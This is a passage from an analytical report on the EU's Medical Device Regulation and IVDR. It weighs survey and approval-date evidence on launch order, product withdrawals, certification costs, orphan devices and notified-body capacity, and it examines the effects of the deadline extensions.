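The comparison over time also depends on memory, because MedTech Europe asked companies in 2024 what they had preferred before, instead of surveying them in both 2020 and 2024. People who have just spent two years on an MDR certificate may remember the old system more fondly than they felt about it at the time. Since the questions were about the effects of the new laws, respondents also had no particular reason to mention other changes, such as their company buying an American competitor or hiring an American sales team.

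Even when companies answer a survey about their plans honestly, they may not launch devices in the order they planned. A company chooses where to apply, but it does not control how long its trials take, when its money runs out or how quickly a reviewer works. It may decide to put the United States first and still get the CE mark earlier because the FDA requires a longer trial. If it applies in both places at once, the approvals can be only a few weeks apart. A survey also counts each company's answer once, whether the company launches one device in ten years or fifty.

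Most of the high-risk heart devices that the FDA approved in the years after May 2017 had gone on sale abroad first. Yet in that month, four years before the MDR applied, Brosky (2017), in *New CE mark rules make the FDA seem user-friendly for cardiovascular devices*, reported from a large cardiology congress in Paris that heart device makers had "already turned their backs on Europe" and were seeking their first approvals in the United States.

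### What approval dates show

Researchers could check the surveys by comparing the CE mark and FDA authorisation dates of every new device since 2021, but no such study seems to exist. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) searched four research databases up to June 2026 and official sources up to October for their review, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. The review relies on surveys of manufacturers for the claim that first launches have moved away from the EU.

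Comparing FDA approval and CE mark dates would be laborious but possible. For its 2012 report, BCG went through the premarket approvals the FDA granted from 2000 to 2011, searched public documents and press releases for the matching CE marks, and found both dates for 172 devices. Ten years later, BCG helped ask companies about their intentions instead. European dates should become easier to find, because manufacturers have had to make more information public through the Eudamed database since May 2026.

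The closest thing to a current study is by Kadakia and colleagues, who found that 80 per cent of high-risk devices had gone on sale abroad first. But the MDR had applied for less than three of the study's eleven years. Its effect is also slow to appear in the figures, because devices that went on sale abroad first typically took about five years to win FDA approval. So a typical one approved in 2023 had first gone on sale in about 2018, under the directives, whereas a device that a company launches first in the United States enters the figures at once.

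The 80 per cent may overstate how often companies now choose to launch abroad first. Even if every company had stopped launching in Europe first on the day the MDR applied, devices launched there in 2017 or 2019 would have kept reaching the FDA for years and been counted in the study as launched abroad first. The rise in US-first launches over the same years is a better guide to recent decisions, although it began well before the MDR applied.

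Of 160 implants, 23 (14 per cent) were launched in the United States first, compared with 23 of the 70 other high-risk devices (33 per cent). Only one orthopaedic device in 24 was launched there first. If the MDR's demand for clinical data were the main reason for starting in the United States, one would expect implants to be the most likely to start there, because the MDR raised its requirements most for them. However, the study gives these breakdowns only for the whole period, so implants may have begun to shift near the end without changing the total much.

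Devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation went on sale in the United States first about twice as often as high-risk devices overall. Kadakia and colleagues counted seven out of 19. In a separate study of breakthrough devices authorised between January 2016 and September 2024, the same lead researcher found that 14 of the 34 high-risk ones had started there, RAPS reported. The designation may have attracted companies to the FDA, as the agency hoped. But a company that already plans to start in the United States has more reason to apply for it. The breakthrough programme is also recent, so its devices come from years when US-first launches were more common anyway.

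### Ten heart catheters

The approval dates of individual products show in more detail how companies have launched devices under each law. Heart catheters that treat an irregular heartbeat are a good case because manufacturers recently introduced a new generation of them. Older models destroy small areas of heart tissue with heat or cold, while the new ones use short electrical pulses, a technique called pulsed field ablation.

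Oguri, Fujiu and Takeda (2026), in *Approval Lag for Ablation Catheters*, collected the month of approval for 26 catheters that had reached the EU, the United States and Japan. Europe approved 23 of them before the United States did, two in the same month and one later, and its average lead was 29.5 months. The table shows the ten that received their CE mark in 2016 or later, the last four of which use pulsed fields.

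| Catheter | Maker | CE mark | Law in application | FDA approval | European lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntellaNav MiFi | Boston Scientific | January 2016 | Directives | April 2020 | 51 months |
| DiamondTemp | Medtronic | December 2017 | Directives | January 2021 | 37 months |
| HeartLight X3 | CardioFocus | March 2019 | Directives | May 2020 | 14 months |
| POLARx | Boston Scientific | February 2020 | Directives | August 2023 | 42 months |
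| IntellaNav StablePoint | Boston Scientific | June 2020 | Directives | February 2024 | 44 months |
| QDOT Micro | Biosense Webster | August 2020 | Directives | March 2023 | 31 months |
| Farawave (Farapulse system) | Boston Scientific | February 2021 | Directives | January 2024 | 35 months |
| Sphere-9 (Affera system) | Medtronic | March 2023 | MDR | October 2024 | 19 months |
| PulseSelect | Medtronic | November 2023 | MDR | December 2023 | 1 month |
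| Varipulse | Biosense Webster | February 2024 | MDR | November 2024 | 9 months |

The fourth column is based on the date of the CE mark. Manufacturers could opt for the MDR before it became compulsory in May 2021, so one of the earlier certificates might in principle fall under the new law.

These ten catheters are one type of product in a single field of medicine, so they are an illustration, not a representative sample of medical devices. Oguri and colleagues also included only catheters that all three regions had approved. The table therefore excludes any catheter that was sold in the United States but never brought to Europe, which is the outcome that critics of the MDR fear most.

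Within those limits, Europe kept its lead. None of the ten, including the three that came under the MDR, obtained FDA approval before its CE mark, although several of the makers are American. Nine of the ten received their CE marks after the Paris congress where speakers said that companies had already left for the United States. The speakers mostly worked with other heart devices and may have been right about those, but their claim did not hold for catheters of this kind.

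Europe's lead shrank from an average of 36 months for the seven catheters under the directives to 10 months for the three under the MDR. Some of this narrowing results from how the study selected its catheters, so not all of it can be attributed to the MDR slowing Europe down or the FDA speeding up. The study included only catheters that already had FDA approval, so recent ones could qualify only if their gap was short. Farawave, for example, received FDA approval 35 months after its CE mark. If Varipulse had waited as long, the FDA would have approved it in January 2027, a year after the study appeared, and it would not have been in the table. Three catheters are too few to tell how much of the narrowing is due to this selection.

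Oguri and colleagues think that companies' own commercial priorities and strategy probably explain the long delays of some pulsed field systems, while manufacturers submitted others to several regulators at closer intervals than earlier devices. PulseSelect appears to be one of the latter, since its two approvals came one month apart. A survey might count its maker as putting the United States first, Europe first or both together, depending on how the manager answering it read the question.

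Two of the ten devices reached Japan before Europe. Japan approved Varipulse two months before the CE mark, which fits the finding that some companies now intend to launch there first. But Japan had approved QDOT Micro in February 2020, six months before the CE mark, when the directives still applied. Companies may therefore launch first in Japan for reasons other than the MDR.

### Software and diagnostic tests

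For software, the evidence suggests that the number of new products in Europe fell sharply, but there is little evidence on whether companies launched them elsewhere instead. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, studied 173 CE-marked AI products that analyse medical images. They counted 33 that entered the European market in 2019, 44 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022.

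The timing fits the MDR, which classifies software more strictly. Antonissen and colleagues name the MDR as a likely cause, along with a saturated market that had put off investors. Some companies may also have rushed to certify nearly finished products under the old law, since the MDR was due to apply from May 2020 until the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. If so, the peak in 2020 and the trough in 2022 are partly the result of products arriving earlier than they otherwise would have.

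The count has two flaws. It uses the March 2023 version of a register, which may have been missing some products certified late in 2022, and that would exaggerate the fall. The researchers also left out products discontinued before March 2023. Most of these presumably dated from earlier years, so omitting them would make the fall look smaller. Neither flaw seems likely to account for a drop from 44 to four.

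The study does not give FDA dates for these products, so it cannot show that they had moved to the United States. Even before the MDR, many companies never sold their software in both Europe and the United States. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* reports that between 2015 and 2020, 240 medical devices based on machine learning received a CE mark and the FDA authorised 222, but only 27 per cent were on sale in both markets. The rest had no launch order to reverse, so a study of software would have to count the products that entered only one market and see whether the balance between the two markets had changed.

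In the BCG and UCLA survey, only a third of executives called the American regulatory system predictable for digital products, and only 15 per cent said the same of the European one. That gap of 18 percentage points was smaller than the 40-point gap for ordinary devices.

There is even less evidence on diagnostic tests. Kadakia and colleagues excluded diagnostic devices, and no one seems to have published a comparison of European and American dates for tests under the IVDR. The main evidence is MedTech Europe's survey, in which large IVD makers reported the steepest fall of any group in preference for starting in Europe, and small IVD makers the mildest. The IVDR was a bigger reform than the MDR, so a large effect would not be surprising. But it has applied for a year less, and the transition for existing tests is still under way. MedTech Europe says it does not know whether the 45 per cent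 of large IVD makers that still prefer to start in Europe will continue to do so as the transition deadlines approach.

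## Which products disappeared from the European market, and why?

About half the device manufacturers in a study for the European Commission had stopped selling some products in the EU since 2021, and most of those blamed the cost of re-approval under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Nobody knows what share of Europe's devices has been withdrawn, because the original number is unknown. Manufacturers have reported few withdrawals of products with no substitute, but the records are limited and mostly recent.

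### Why nobody can count the losses

In July 2022, a year after the MDR began to apply, MedTech Europe (2022) warned of withdrawals in every product category. More than half the manufacturers in its survey planned to cut their ranges, and those companies intended to discontinue 33 per cent of their devices. The respondents accounted for an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of the market by revenue.

The 33 per cent applies only to the companies that planned cuts. If these companies had about as many products each as the others, they planned to withdraw roughly a sixth of all devices. MedTech Europe put the number of devices certified under the old directives at more than 500,000, so a sixth would be over 80,000. These were only plans, and the EU extended the deadlines the following year. In a later survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 51 of 161 device makers said the extension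 had affected their decisions about moving products to the MDR.

Checking whether 80,000 devices really vanished would require lists of what was on sale in 2021 and what is on sale now, but no list exists for 2021. The EU's earlier database held only some information on class I devices, according to the European Commission. Manufacturers have had to register devices in its successor, Eudamed, only since 28 May 2026, and they had until 28 November to add those already on the market (HPRA's *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, guidance from the Irish regulator). A nearly complete list has only just become possible, and it will probably omit products that manufacturers dropped before they had to register them.

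Any count also depends on the definition of a device. The Commission cites a World Health Organization figure of more than two million medical technologies in Europe, four times MedTech Europe's number for certified devices. The Austrian institute counts catalogue numbers, so a bone screw sold in 20 lengths may count as 20 devices. If the manufacturer drops the five least popular lengths, that may count as five withdrawals, even if surgeons hardly notice. By this measure, 152 manufacturers still had 134,018 legacy devices on the market in October 2025, an average of nearly 900 each.

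Certificates are easier to count than products, but they are a poor measure of how many products disappeared. Notified bodies had issued 17,507 certificates under the MDR by October 2025, compared with 25,034 valid under the old directives in April 2022. Many manufacturers are still waiting for a decision or have not yet applied, and a single certificate can cover one product or hundreds.

### What manufacturers stopped selling

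The best evidence comes from three surveys that the Austrian National Public Health Institute ran with two consultancies. Its *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports the results of the third, which describes the position on 31 October 2025. That survey covers 213 companies, including 152 that make devices and 49 that make in vitro diagnostics (IVDs). Three quarters of the companies had fewer than 250 employees, and 80 were Spanish or German.

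The table compares the device makers' answers with those from a year earlier. In the third survey, companies that had stopped selling a product chose up to three main reasons from a fixed list (questionnaire, Austrian National Public Health Institute, 2026).

| Device makers | Second survey (October 2024) | Third survey (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 161 | 152 |
| Had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021 | 78 (48%) | 73 (48%) |
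| Reason: revenue did not justify the cost of re-approval under the MDR | 61 | 46 |
| Reason: low sales volumes | 31 | 37 |
| Reason: low profitability | 19 | 19 |
| Reason: replacement by updated or new products | 19 | 16 |
| Reason: end of the product's life cycle | 18 | 14 |
| Reason: supply disruption | 5 | 2 |
| Reason: recall or safety concern | 1 | 1 |
| Orphan or niche devices affected | 9 | 5 |

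Re-approval cost was the only listed reason that mentioned the MDR. In the third survey, 63 per cent of the companies that had stopped selling a product chose it, or 30 per cent of all device makers that responded. The MDR may have had more influence than these figures suggest, because some companies that ticked only "low sales" might have kept the product if they had not had to pay for a new certificate. It may also have had less influence than the 63 per cent suggests, because a company could tick re-approval cost and also say that it was replacing the product anyway. The institute published only totals, so readers cannot tell how often companies gave both answers.

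The survey also recorded only whether a company had stopped supplying "some devices", so a manufacturer that retired one old model counts the same as one that abandoned half its range. There is no comparable figure from before the MDR, when manufacturers also retired old models.

The institute could not calculate a response rate, because the survey link circulated through trade associations, authorities and social media. Companies that had given up on the European market were probably the least likely to answer. Only six of the 213 respondents sold solely outside the EU.

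Among withdrawn products, respondents most often mentioned those in a broad category of equipment, software and consumables, with 23 mentions. Joint prostheses, bone plates and other non-powered implants came next with 11. Powered implants such as pacemakers had one mention, but only five respondents sold any.

Some companies explained their decisions. One had made dissolvable screws and plates for holding bones together. It lacked enough clinical data on these class III devices for every combination of use, patient group and type of operation, and decided that the necessary studies would cost too much compared with what the products earned. The company called the requirement disproportionate. A regulator might answer that surgeons had been using an implant in ways that nobody had properly studied, which the reform was partly meant to prevent. Without knowing how well the implants worked,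 one can't say whether patients were better or worse off without them.

Another company sold small quantities in Europe under the directives, then stopped to concentrate on the United States. First-hand reports of such a decision are rare, but the company did not mention moving any staff.

Other withdrawals may not have harmed patients. In the second survey, one manufacturer had sold its product to another company. Another had been selling a supplier's product under its own brand and could not reach an agreement with the supplier that satisfied the MDR. In both cases, the same device may still be on sale under a different name.

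### Diagnostic tests

In the third survey, 30 of 49 IVD makers (61 per cent) had stopped supplying some tests since 2022, up from 24 of 60 (40 per cent) a year earlier. Nineteen of the 30 cited low sales, 17 replacement by newer products, six the end of a product's life cycle and four low profitability. Nine had withdrawn tests that they sold under their own brand but did not make. None reported withdrawing orphan or niche tests.

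According to the institute's chart, none of the 30 blamed the cost of re-approval under the IVDR. A year earlier, 15 of the 24 had, making it the most common reason. The problem seems unlikely to have disappeared within a year, particularly when device makers still put it first. An error in the chart or the underlying data seems more likely, so the zero is poor evidence that the IVDR had stopped causing withdrawals.

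The second survey also gives one of the few figures on products instead of companies. The 60 IVD manufacturers sold 11,562 tests and planned to move 7,265 of them (63 per cent) to the new law. The remaining 37 per cent is an unreliable estimate of future losses, because some manufacturers may have left out tests that already had a new certificate, and others were probably retiring old models. The same manufacturers planned to seek certificates for 395 new tests, far fewer than the 4,297 they did not list for transfer.

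### The EY study

The consultancy EY ran a separate study for the Commission in 2023 and 2024. In its online survey of 470 respondents, 57 per cent said they had reduced their device ranges and 24 per cent said they had stopped producing devices for the EU market because of the new laws, according to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026). These percentages presumably cover only the companies among the 470, since EY also questioned notified bodies, authorities and health institutions.

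The 24 per cent could mean companies that stopped making some of their devices for Europe or all of them. The first is more plausible, because a company that had left Europe completely would have little reason to answer. RAPS also gives a figure of 17 per cent for companies that stopped producing devices entirely because of certification costs and paperwork, but does not explain how that figure relates to the 24 per cent.

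Press accounts conflict on which companies cut their product ranges. RAPS reports that 69 per cent of large companies had done so, but only 13 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. *Survey confirms the EU's regs are inhibiting innovation in the EU* (McCarty, 2026) stresses that small and medium-sized companies were withdrawing products and that some were abandoning the EU.

The figures in the RAPS account are also hard to reconcile. For 69 and 13 per cent to average 57, nearly four fifths of the companies would have to be large, but about a quarter were large in the Austrian institute's third survey. The 13 per cent may come from a different question or be a share of a different group, so it is weak evidence that small companies were little affected.

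Large companies could still be more likely to report a cut simply because they sell more products. A company with a thousand devices can drop 50 and stay in Europe, while one with a single device has to keep it or leave.

### How much a product has to earn

Every manufacturer of medium- or high-risk devices needs a certificate for its quality management system. For class III devices and many class IIb implants, it generally also needs one for the product. In the Austrian institute's third survey, the median cost of a first product certificate was €100,000, and the median cost of maintaining it was €30,000 a year. The median fees charged by notified bodies were €50,000 for the first certificate and €20,000 a year for maintenance. Much of the remaining cost was probably the company's own work.

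Suppose a company is deciding whether to certify an old implant under the MDR. The certificate would cost €100,000 at the start and €150,000 in maintenance over its five-year life, an average of €50,000 a year. If the company keeps 30 cents of every euro of sales after paying to make and deliver the implant, it would need yearly sales of about €167,000 (€50,000 ÷ 0.30) to avoid losing money by keeping the implant on the market.

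The next table shows the threshold for other costs and margins. The €1 million trial cost is assumed for illustration, and the other costs come from the survey.

| Costs included | Total over five years | Yearly sales needed if the company keeps 30% | Yearly sales needed if it keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median certificate and maintenance | €250,000 | €167,000 | €100,000 |
| The same, plus the median clinical evaluation for a class III device (€50,000) | €300,000 | €200,000 | €120,000 |
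| Average certificate and maintenance instead of median | €426,000 | €284,000 | €170,000 |
| Median certificate and maintenance, plus a €1 million trial | €1,250,000 | €833,000 | €500,000 |

The calculation assumes that sales stay steady, that the company already has its quality system certificate and that the implant needs its own product certificate. It leaves out interest, which would raise the threshold because the largest payment comes first. A company might also drop an implant that breaks even, if it could make more money by putting its engineers on other work, or keep an unprofitable one because surgeons who buy it also buy the company's other products.

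The thresholds are small for a large manufacturer, but they could easily be too high for an old device that sells a few hundred units a year. This fits the survey, in which low sales were the second most common reason for withdrawal. Where many sizes or models share a certificate, each has to earn much less. The manufacturers in the survey held 772 MDR certificates covering 49,671 catalogue numbers, or about 64 per certificate.

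Manufacturers also paid for certificates and renewals under the directives, so only the increase in these costs is due to the MDR. A withdrawal is attributable to the MDR if the product earned enough to cover the old costs but not the new ones. The survey included no question about the old costs.

The median may also be misleading, because only 46 manufacturers reported the cost of a first product certificate, and their figures ranged from €15,000 to €1.3 million. All of them had obtained the certificate, so the figures leave out the products that companies dropped. Those would probably have cost more to certify, or at least more relative to their sales.

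Renewal may be cheaper than companies expected. In the second survey, manufacturers that had not yet renewed a product certificate expected to pay a median of €100,000. A year later, five manufacturers that had renewed one reported a median of €22,000, which would lower the 30 per cent threshold to about €115,000 for the next five years. But five companies are too few to settle the question, and their average was €159,400, so at least one paid far more than the median.

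### Devices for rare conditions

EU guidance defines an orphan device as one for a condition affecting no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU. The device must also either have too few alternatives or be expected to benefit patients more than the alternatives do. If such a device disappears, doctors may have to improvise or use something designed for other patients.

Suppose one company supplies a heart catheter that surgeons use on 500 newborns a year across the EU. With the median certification costs and a 30 per cent margin, the company breaks even at about €330 per catheter. If it also needs a €1 million trial, the break-even price rises to about €1,670. The cost of certification therefore need not force the catheter off the market, but the cost of new clinical data might, particularly if hospitals refuse to pay more. Finding enough newborns for a trial could also be difficult, however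 much the company spends. A device used on 12,000 patients a year, the most the definition allows, needs to bring in only about €14 per patient to cover its certification.

In the Austrian institute's surveys, nine companies in 2024 and five in 2025 reported withdrawing orphan or niche devices, out of 70 or more that had withdrawn something. That is a small share, but few manufacturers make such devices. The institute did not publish how many of its respondents did, so five could be a small fraction of them or most of them. The results also don't name the devices, so outsiders cannot check whether doctors had a substitute.

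Companies' stated plans are more worrying. The European Commission reports that in MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, only 52 per cent of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the MDR, and 29 per cent planned to move none.

Doctors, who have less to gain commercially from a looser law, have raised the same concern. BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025), a report by a federation of European medical societies, lists "disappearing devices" and the lack of special regulatory pathways among health professionals' worries. The federation agreed that the directives needed reform and wanted clinical evidence to be more transparent, so it was not simply asking for lower standards. In a later version of the report, the BioMed Alliance (2025) recommended cutting the cost of assessment for orphan and paediatric devices.

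The EU issued guidance on clinical evidence for orphan devices in June 2024. It has also funded a support grant, and the European Medicines Agency has started a pilot programme to help developers of these devices. The Commission reports that doctors and companies still want a dedicated route to approval.

Some tests for rare conditions have never had a commercial manufacturer, because hospital laboratories make their own. The IVDR sets conditions for these in-house tests, and laboratories complain about the documentation and about having to show that no equivalent product is on sale. At one large Belgian university hospital, about half of all diagnostic tests were in-house, and 70 per cent of those had no commercial alternative. The Commission also cites a forecast, from a workshop with health professionals and patients who wanted the rules changed, that laboratories would discontinue 75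 per cent of such tests. If even a small part of that came true, patients could lose tests, and the losses would not appear in any survey of manufacturers.

### Signs that patients went without

Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to give advance notice if they expect to interrupt or end the supply of a device and the disruption could seriously harm patients or public health. The European Commission had counted about 40 notices by December 2025, when it published its evaluation. About a third concerned devices with no alternative.

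Thirteen notices is very few among hundreds of thousands of devices, which suggests that most withdrawals in 2025 did not leave patients without treatment. But the system started too late to record products that companies dropped between 2021 and 2024, and it relies on manufacturers to judge whether a withdrawal is dangerous. Some of the notices may also not be due to the MDR, since a factory fire would require one too.

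National authorities can also allow a device onto their market without the normal assessment when patients need it. They granted 750 of these derogations under the MDR from 2020 and 49 under the IVDR from 2022. An EU-wide version of the procedure has been used only once. The 750 derogations cover fewer than 750 devices, because several countries often granted one for the same product. The count also begins in the first year of the pandemic, when authorities needed emergency supplies, so some derogations may have been unrelated to the MDR's stricter requirements. A derogation is evidence that a device lacked a certificate, but patients in that country could still get it.

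Hospitals report shortages much more often. Almost 60 per cent of the health professionals whose answers the Commission cites had faced a device shortage in the previous three years, and 61 per cent of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages where they worked. The consequences were worst for children, people with rare diseases and patients who needed implants in unusual sizes. But shortages, unlike withdrawals, may be temporary, and broken supply chains caused many shortages in these years.

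### What the Commission concluded

The Commission concluded it could not yet "credibly estimate" how much the regulations alone had affected device availability, partly because it had no reliable baseline for the number of devices on sale.

In its proposal to amend the laws, published with the evaluation, the European Commission (2025) nevertheless wrote that weaknesses in the rules "affect the availability of devices". The two statements are compatible. So many manufacturers named re-approval costs that the MDR very probably caused some withdrawals, but a count of companies cannot show how many products they withdrew or how many of those they would have kept under the old law.

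Manufacturers have yet to decide whether to keep many of their products on the European market. In October 2025, 38 per cent of device makers in the Austrian institute's survey had certified no more than a tenth of the products they planned to move to the MDR, while 35 per cent had certified more than nine tenths. Those that have certified few products can keep selling their legacy devices until the transition ends in 2027 or 2028, provided they meet its conditions, and may still decide that some are not worth certifying.

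## How much of the trouble came from the rules, and how much from the way they were introduced?

Both the rules and the way they were introduced caused trouble. When the MDR began to apply, Europe had too few notified bodies to certify existing and new products at once. That shortage has largely eased for medical devices, but getting a product certificate still usually takes more than a year, so the shortage cannot have been the whole problem.

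### How the queue formed

Every notified body had to apply for designation, even if it had worked under the directives. A joint team of Commission and national experts assessed the applicant, which then had to correct any faults before its national authority could designate it. The process took an average of 1,041 days under the MDR and 1,166 under the IVDR, according to the European Commission.

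The timetable left almost no room for such a delay. The MDR entered into force in May 2017 and was originally due to apply in May 2020, 1,096 days later. A body that applied on the first day and took the average time would have had less than two months left to certify devices, and bodies could not actually apply until November 2017.

Meanwhile, demand for notified bodies' services grew, because old products needed new certificates and some products moved to a higher risk class and needed a notified body for the first time. New devices joined the same queue but had no old certificate to rely on while they waited. By February 2021, three months before the MDR applied, manufacturers had filed 1,840 applications and received 224 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute.

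The two slowest steps in designation both involved correcting faults. It took a median of 245 days for the notified body to prepare its corrections and the national authority to check them, and 197 days from the joint team's opinion on those corrections to the authority's decision. The Commission points out that neither step involved the joint team. Its own experts sit on that team, so it has some interest in saying this, but the figures do suggest that the European part of the check was not the main cause of delay.

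Lawmakers chose stricter checks on notified bodies after the PIP breast implant scandal, and those checks were bound to take time. But lawmakers could have tied manufacturers' deadlines to when enough notified bodies were ready, instead of fixing the dates in advance. The pandemic then made the situation worse by disrupting factory audits and clinical trials.

### How far capacity has recovered

By October 2025, authorities had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR, 45 of which had also worked under the directives. Another 12 applications were pending. The most recent successful applicants needed 745 days. The Commission judges that capacity for medical devices is now comparable to what it was under the directives, and companies no longer name it as a main problem.

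The institute's surveys show how output has grown.

| End of October | Applications filed so far | Certificates issued so far | Applications filed in the past year | Certificates issued in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 4,200 (13 months) | 1,488 (13 months) |
| 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 9,726 | 3,609 |
| 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 10,191 | 4,898 |
| 2025 | 33,175 | 17,549 | 5,138 | 7,052 |

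In the year to October 2025, notified bodies issued more certificates than they received applications, and 44 per cent more than in the year before. The number of bodies barely changed, so most of the growth came from existing bodies hiring staff, gaining experience or finishing work they had begun earlier. The yearly figures are approximate because some bodies changed how they count.

Applications outnumbered certificates by about 15,600, but that difference doesn't measure how many products are waiting. Some 7,400 of the applications were for changes to certificates already issued under the MDR. The total also includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to more than one certificate. In addition, neither figure counts individual devices.

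The total number of MDR certificates also overstates progress in replacing the roughly 25,000 certificates that were valid under the directives in 2022. Only about 10,600 of the MDR certificates were first certificates, and the rest presumably updated or replaced earlier MDR ones. If notified bodies had to replace every old certificate one for one and kept issuing about 4,200 first certificates a year, they would finish in early 2029, just after the last deadline for devices. They probably have fewer to replace, because manufacturers have dropped some products, but new devices need first certificates too.

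The number of notified bodies is also a poor guide to whether a particular company can find one. Each body may certify only the types of device its designation covers, and few bodies qualify for some complex types, such as powered implants. To add a type, a body must repeat the whole designation process. By the time of the Commission's evaluation, authorities had completed three of nine such requests. In October 2025, 15 of the 51 bodies had not yet issued a certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality system.

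It is too early to say whether notified bodies have enough capacity for diagnostic tests. By October 2025, the 19 bodies designated under the IVDR had received 3,634 applications and issued 2,194 certificates. Both totals were growing quickly, and most tests had never needed a notified body before.

### Why manufacturers and notified bodies report different waits

Most notified bodies report that certification takes between one and two years. Of the 36 that had issued a combined certificate for a product and a quality system, 53 per cent said it usually took 13 to 18 months and 28 per cent said 19 to 24 months. For a quality system alone, 59 per cent said 13 to 18 months and 33 per cent said six to 12 months.

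In MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, manufacturers reported an average wait of 21.8 months, longer than the notified bodies' figures, probably mainly because they included steps before the contract was signed. The notified bodies count only from the day both parties sign the contract until the certificate is issued.

The wait between a formal application and a signed contract was less than two months for 64 per cent of files and more than six months for only 5 per cent. These figures leave out the time a company spends finding a notified body and talking to it before applying. The surveys also calculate averages differently. Each notified body counts once, however few certificates it has issued, while a few very long cases can raise an average across companies. MedTech Europe also asked its question a year and a half earlier, when the queue was worse.

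As in the American dispute of 2010, the shorter measure is fairer to the reviewer, but the longer one matters more to a start-up deciding where to launch.

Waits have so far shown little sign of falling as capacity has grown, as they should have if congestion were the main cause. The Commission's evaluation, using answers from late 2024, put the usual time at six to 18 months for a quality system and 13 to 24 months for a quality system and product together. A year later, after the large rise in output, 92 per cent of notified bodies were still in the first range and 81 per cent in the second. These ranges are wide enough to hide an improvement of several months, and many certificates issued in 2025 came from applications filed when the queue was longer. The figures therefore do not rule out congestion, but they give reason to doubt that waits will return to their length under the directives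 once the transition ends.

### What else slowed certification

Notified bodies blame manufacturers for a large part of the delay. In October 2025, 37 of the 51 bodies said that at most half the submissions they received contained all the required documents. The bodies check this before they review what the documents say. The share of bodies giving this answer was about the same three years earlier, so manufacturers do not seem to have learned much from experience.

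Clinical files were especially weak. The Commission reports that 71 per cent of notified bodies found more than half of manufacturers' clinical evaluation reports incomplete or inaccurate, and 53 per cent found these problems in more than three quarters. Better clinical evidence was the main purpose of the reform, so these failures are hard to dismiss as paperwork. Some manufacturers may have lacked the data, while others had it but presented it badly.

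The Commission found that notified bodies and their customers were almost equally responsible for the time taken. It cites surveys of both groups, which makes the finding more credible than complaints from either side. Notified bodies, for example, have an obvious reason to blame their customers.

In the institute's survey, the most common reason notified bodies gave for refusing an application was that the product fell outside what they could certify (38 per cent of the reasons given), followed by incomplete applications (25 per cent). They cited their own lack of resources in only 4 per cent of cases. This figure understates the shortage, because a busy body can make applicants wait without refusing them, and companies may not apply to a body they know is full.

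Manufacturers can fairly reply that they did not always know what to submit, so an incomplete file can be the fault of the company, the guidance or both. Authorities have published more than 100 guidance documents since 2017, many of them after companies had started preparing their files. Only about 40 per cent of respondents to a Commission consultation thought that this guidance made the law clearer. Notified bodies may also interpret the same requirement differently. When national authorities disagree about whether a product is a medical device, or which class it belongs to, they can use an informal procedure, but it takes 347 days on average and ends without a binding answer.

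Early conversations between companies and notified bodies seem to help only modestly. About three quarters of the bodies that had held them estimated that the conversations shortened the assessment by less than a quarter or not at all. Notified bodies spend more than 30 per cent of their staff time, the equivalent of over 1,500 full-time jobs, on administration and support.

The late database, Eudamed, probably did less to lengthen the queue, because notified bodies could assess devices without it. In 2017 the Commission expected Eudamed to be fully working and compulsory between 2022 and 2024. Four of its six modules became compulsory only in May 2026, and the one for clinical investigations was still under development in late 2025. The delay left doctors and patients without information they should have had under the law, and companies had to keep registering products in separate national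 systems.

### The extensions

The EU responded to the delays by repeatedly moving its deadlines.

| Law | Adopted | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2020/561 | April 2020 | Postponed the MDR from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic |
| Regulation 2022/112 | January 2022 | Gave existing diagnostic tests more time |
| Regulation 2023/607 | March 2023 | Let existing devices stay on sale until December 2027 or December 2028, depending on risk |
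| Regulation 2024/1860 | June 2024 | Extended the deadlines for tests again, to between December 2027 and December 2029, and phased in Eudamed |

Regulation 2023/607 mattered most for medical devices. Under the original timetable, the last certificates issued under the directives would have expired in May 2024. The regulation extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. It also abolished a cutoff date after which distributors would have had to throw away safe, unsold devices.

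To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply for an MDR certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September, and it could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of the institute's surveys. Some of these applications may have been rushed. The number of notified bodies that considered fewer than a quarter of submissions complete rose from 17 out of 43 to 23 out of 49 over the same months.

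Without the extension, the losses could have been severe. By the end of April 2024, a month before the old deadline, notified bodies had issued about 4,900 first certificates under the MDR, a fifth of the number valid under the directives two years earlier. Hospitals would very likely still have faced widespread shortages even if authorities had exempted essential products, and even though some manufacturers would have finished certification sooner under a firm deadline.

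The extensions did much less for innovation. A catheter certified in 2018 could stay on sale with its old certificate, while a new catheter needed an MDR certificate from its first day on the market. Manufacturers also had a reason not to improve old products, because a significant design change could end a device's right to stay on sale under the old rules. New devices benefited only indirectly, because notified bodies could spread their work on old products over more years.

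Repeated extensions also make the effect of the MDR harder to measure. Many products on sale today have never met its requirements, so it is too early to count them as having survived the reform. Some companies dropped products before 2023 because they expected to face the 2024 deadline, and might have kept them if they had known it would move. Those losses resulted from a timetable that the EU later abandoned. Researchers who survey companies only on whether the MDR caused a withdrawal cannot distinguish these losses from those caused by the lasting requirements. Companies that met the original deadlines also took on costs that slower competitors had put off.

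Notified bodies may face another heavy workload in the next few years. MDR certificates last five years, so those from 2022 and 2023 come up for renewal in 2027 and 2028, when notified bodies will also have to finish work on the remaining legacy devices.

### Which problems are likely to last

The shortage of notified bodies came mostly from the way the rules were introduced, and more time has largely solved it for ordinary devices. The one-off work of re-certifying old products should also end by 2029. But the higher standard of clinical evidence and the cost of maintaining a certificate are permanent features of the law, and adding notified bodies would not reduce the cost of a trial.

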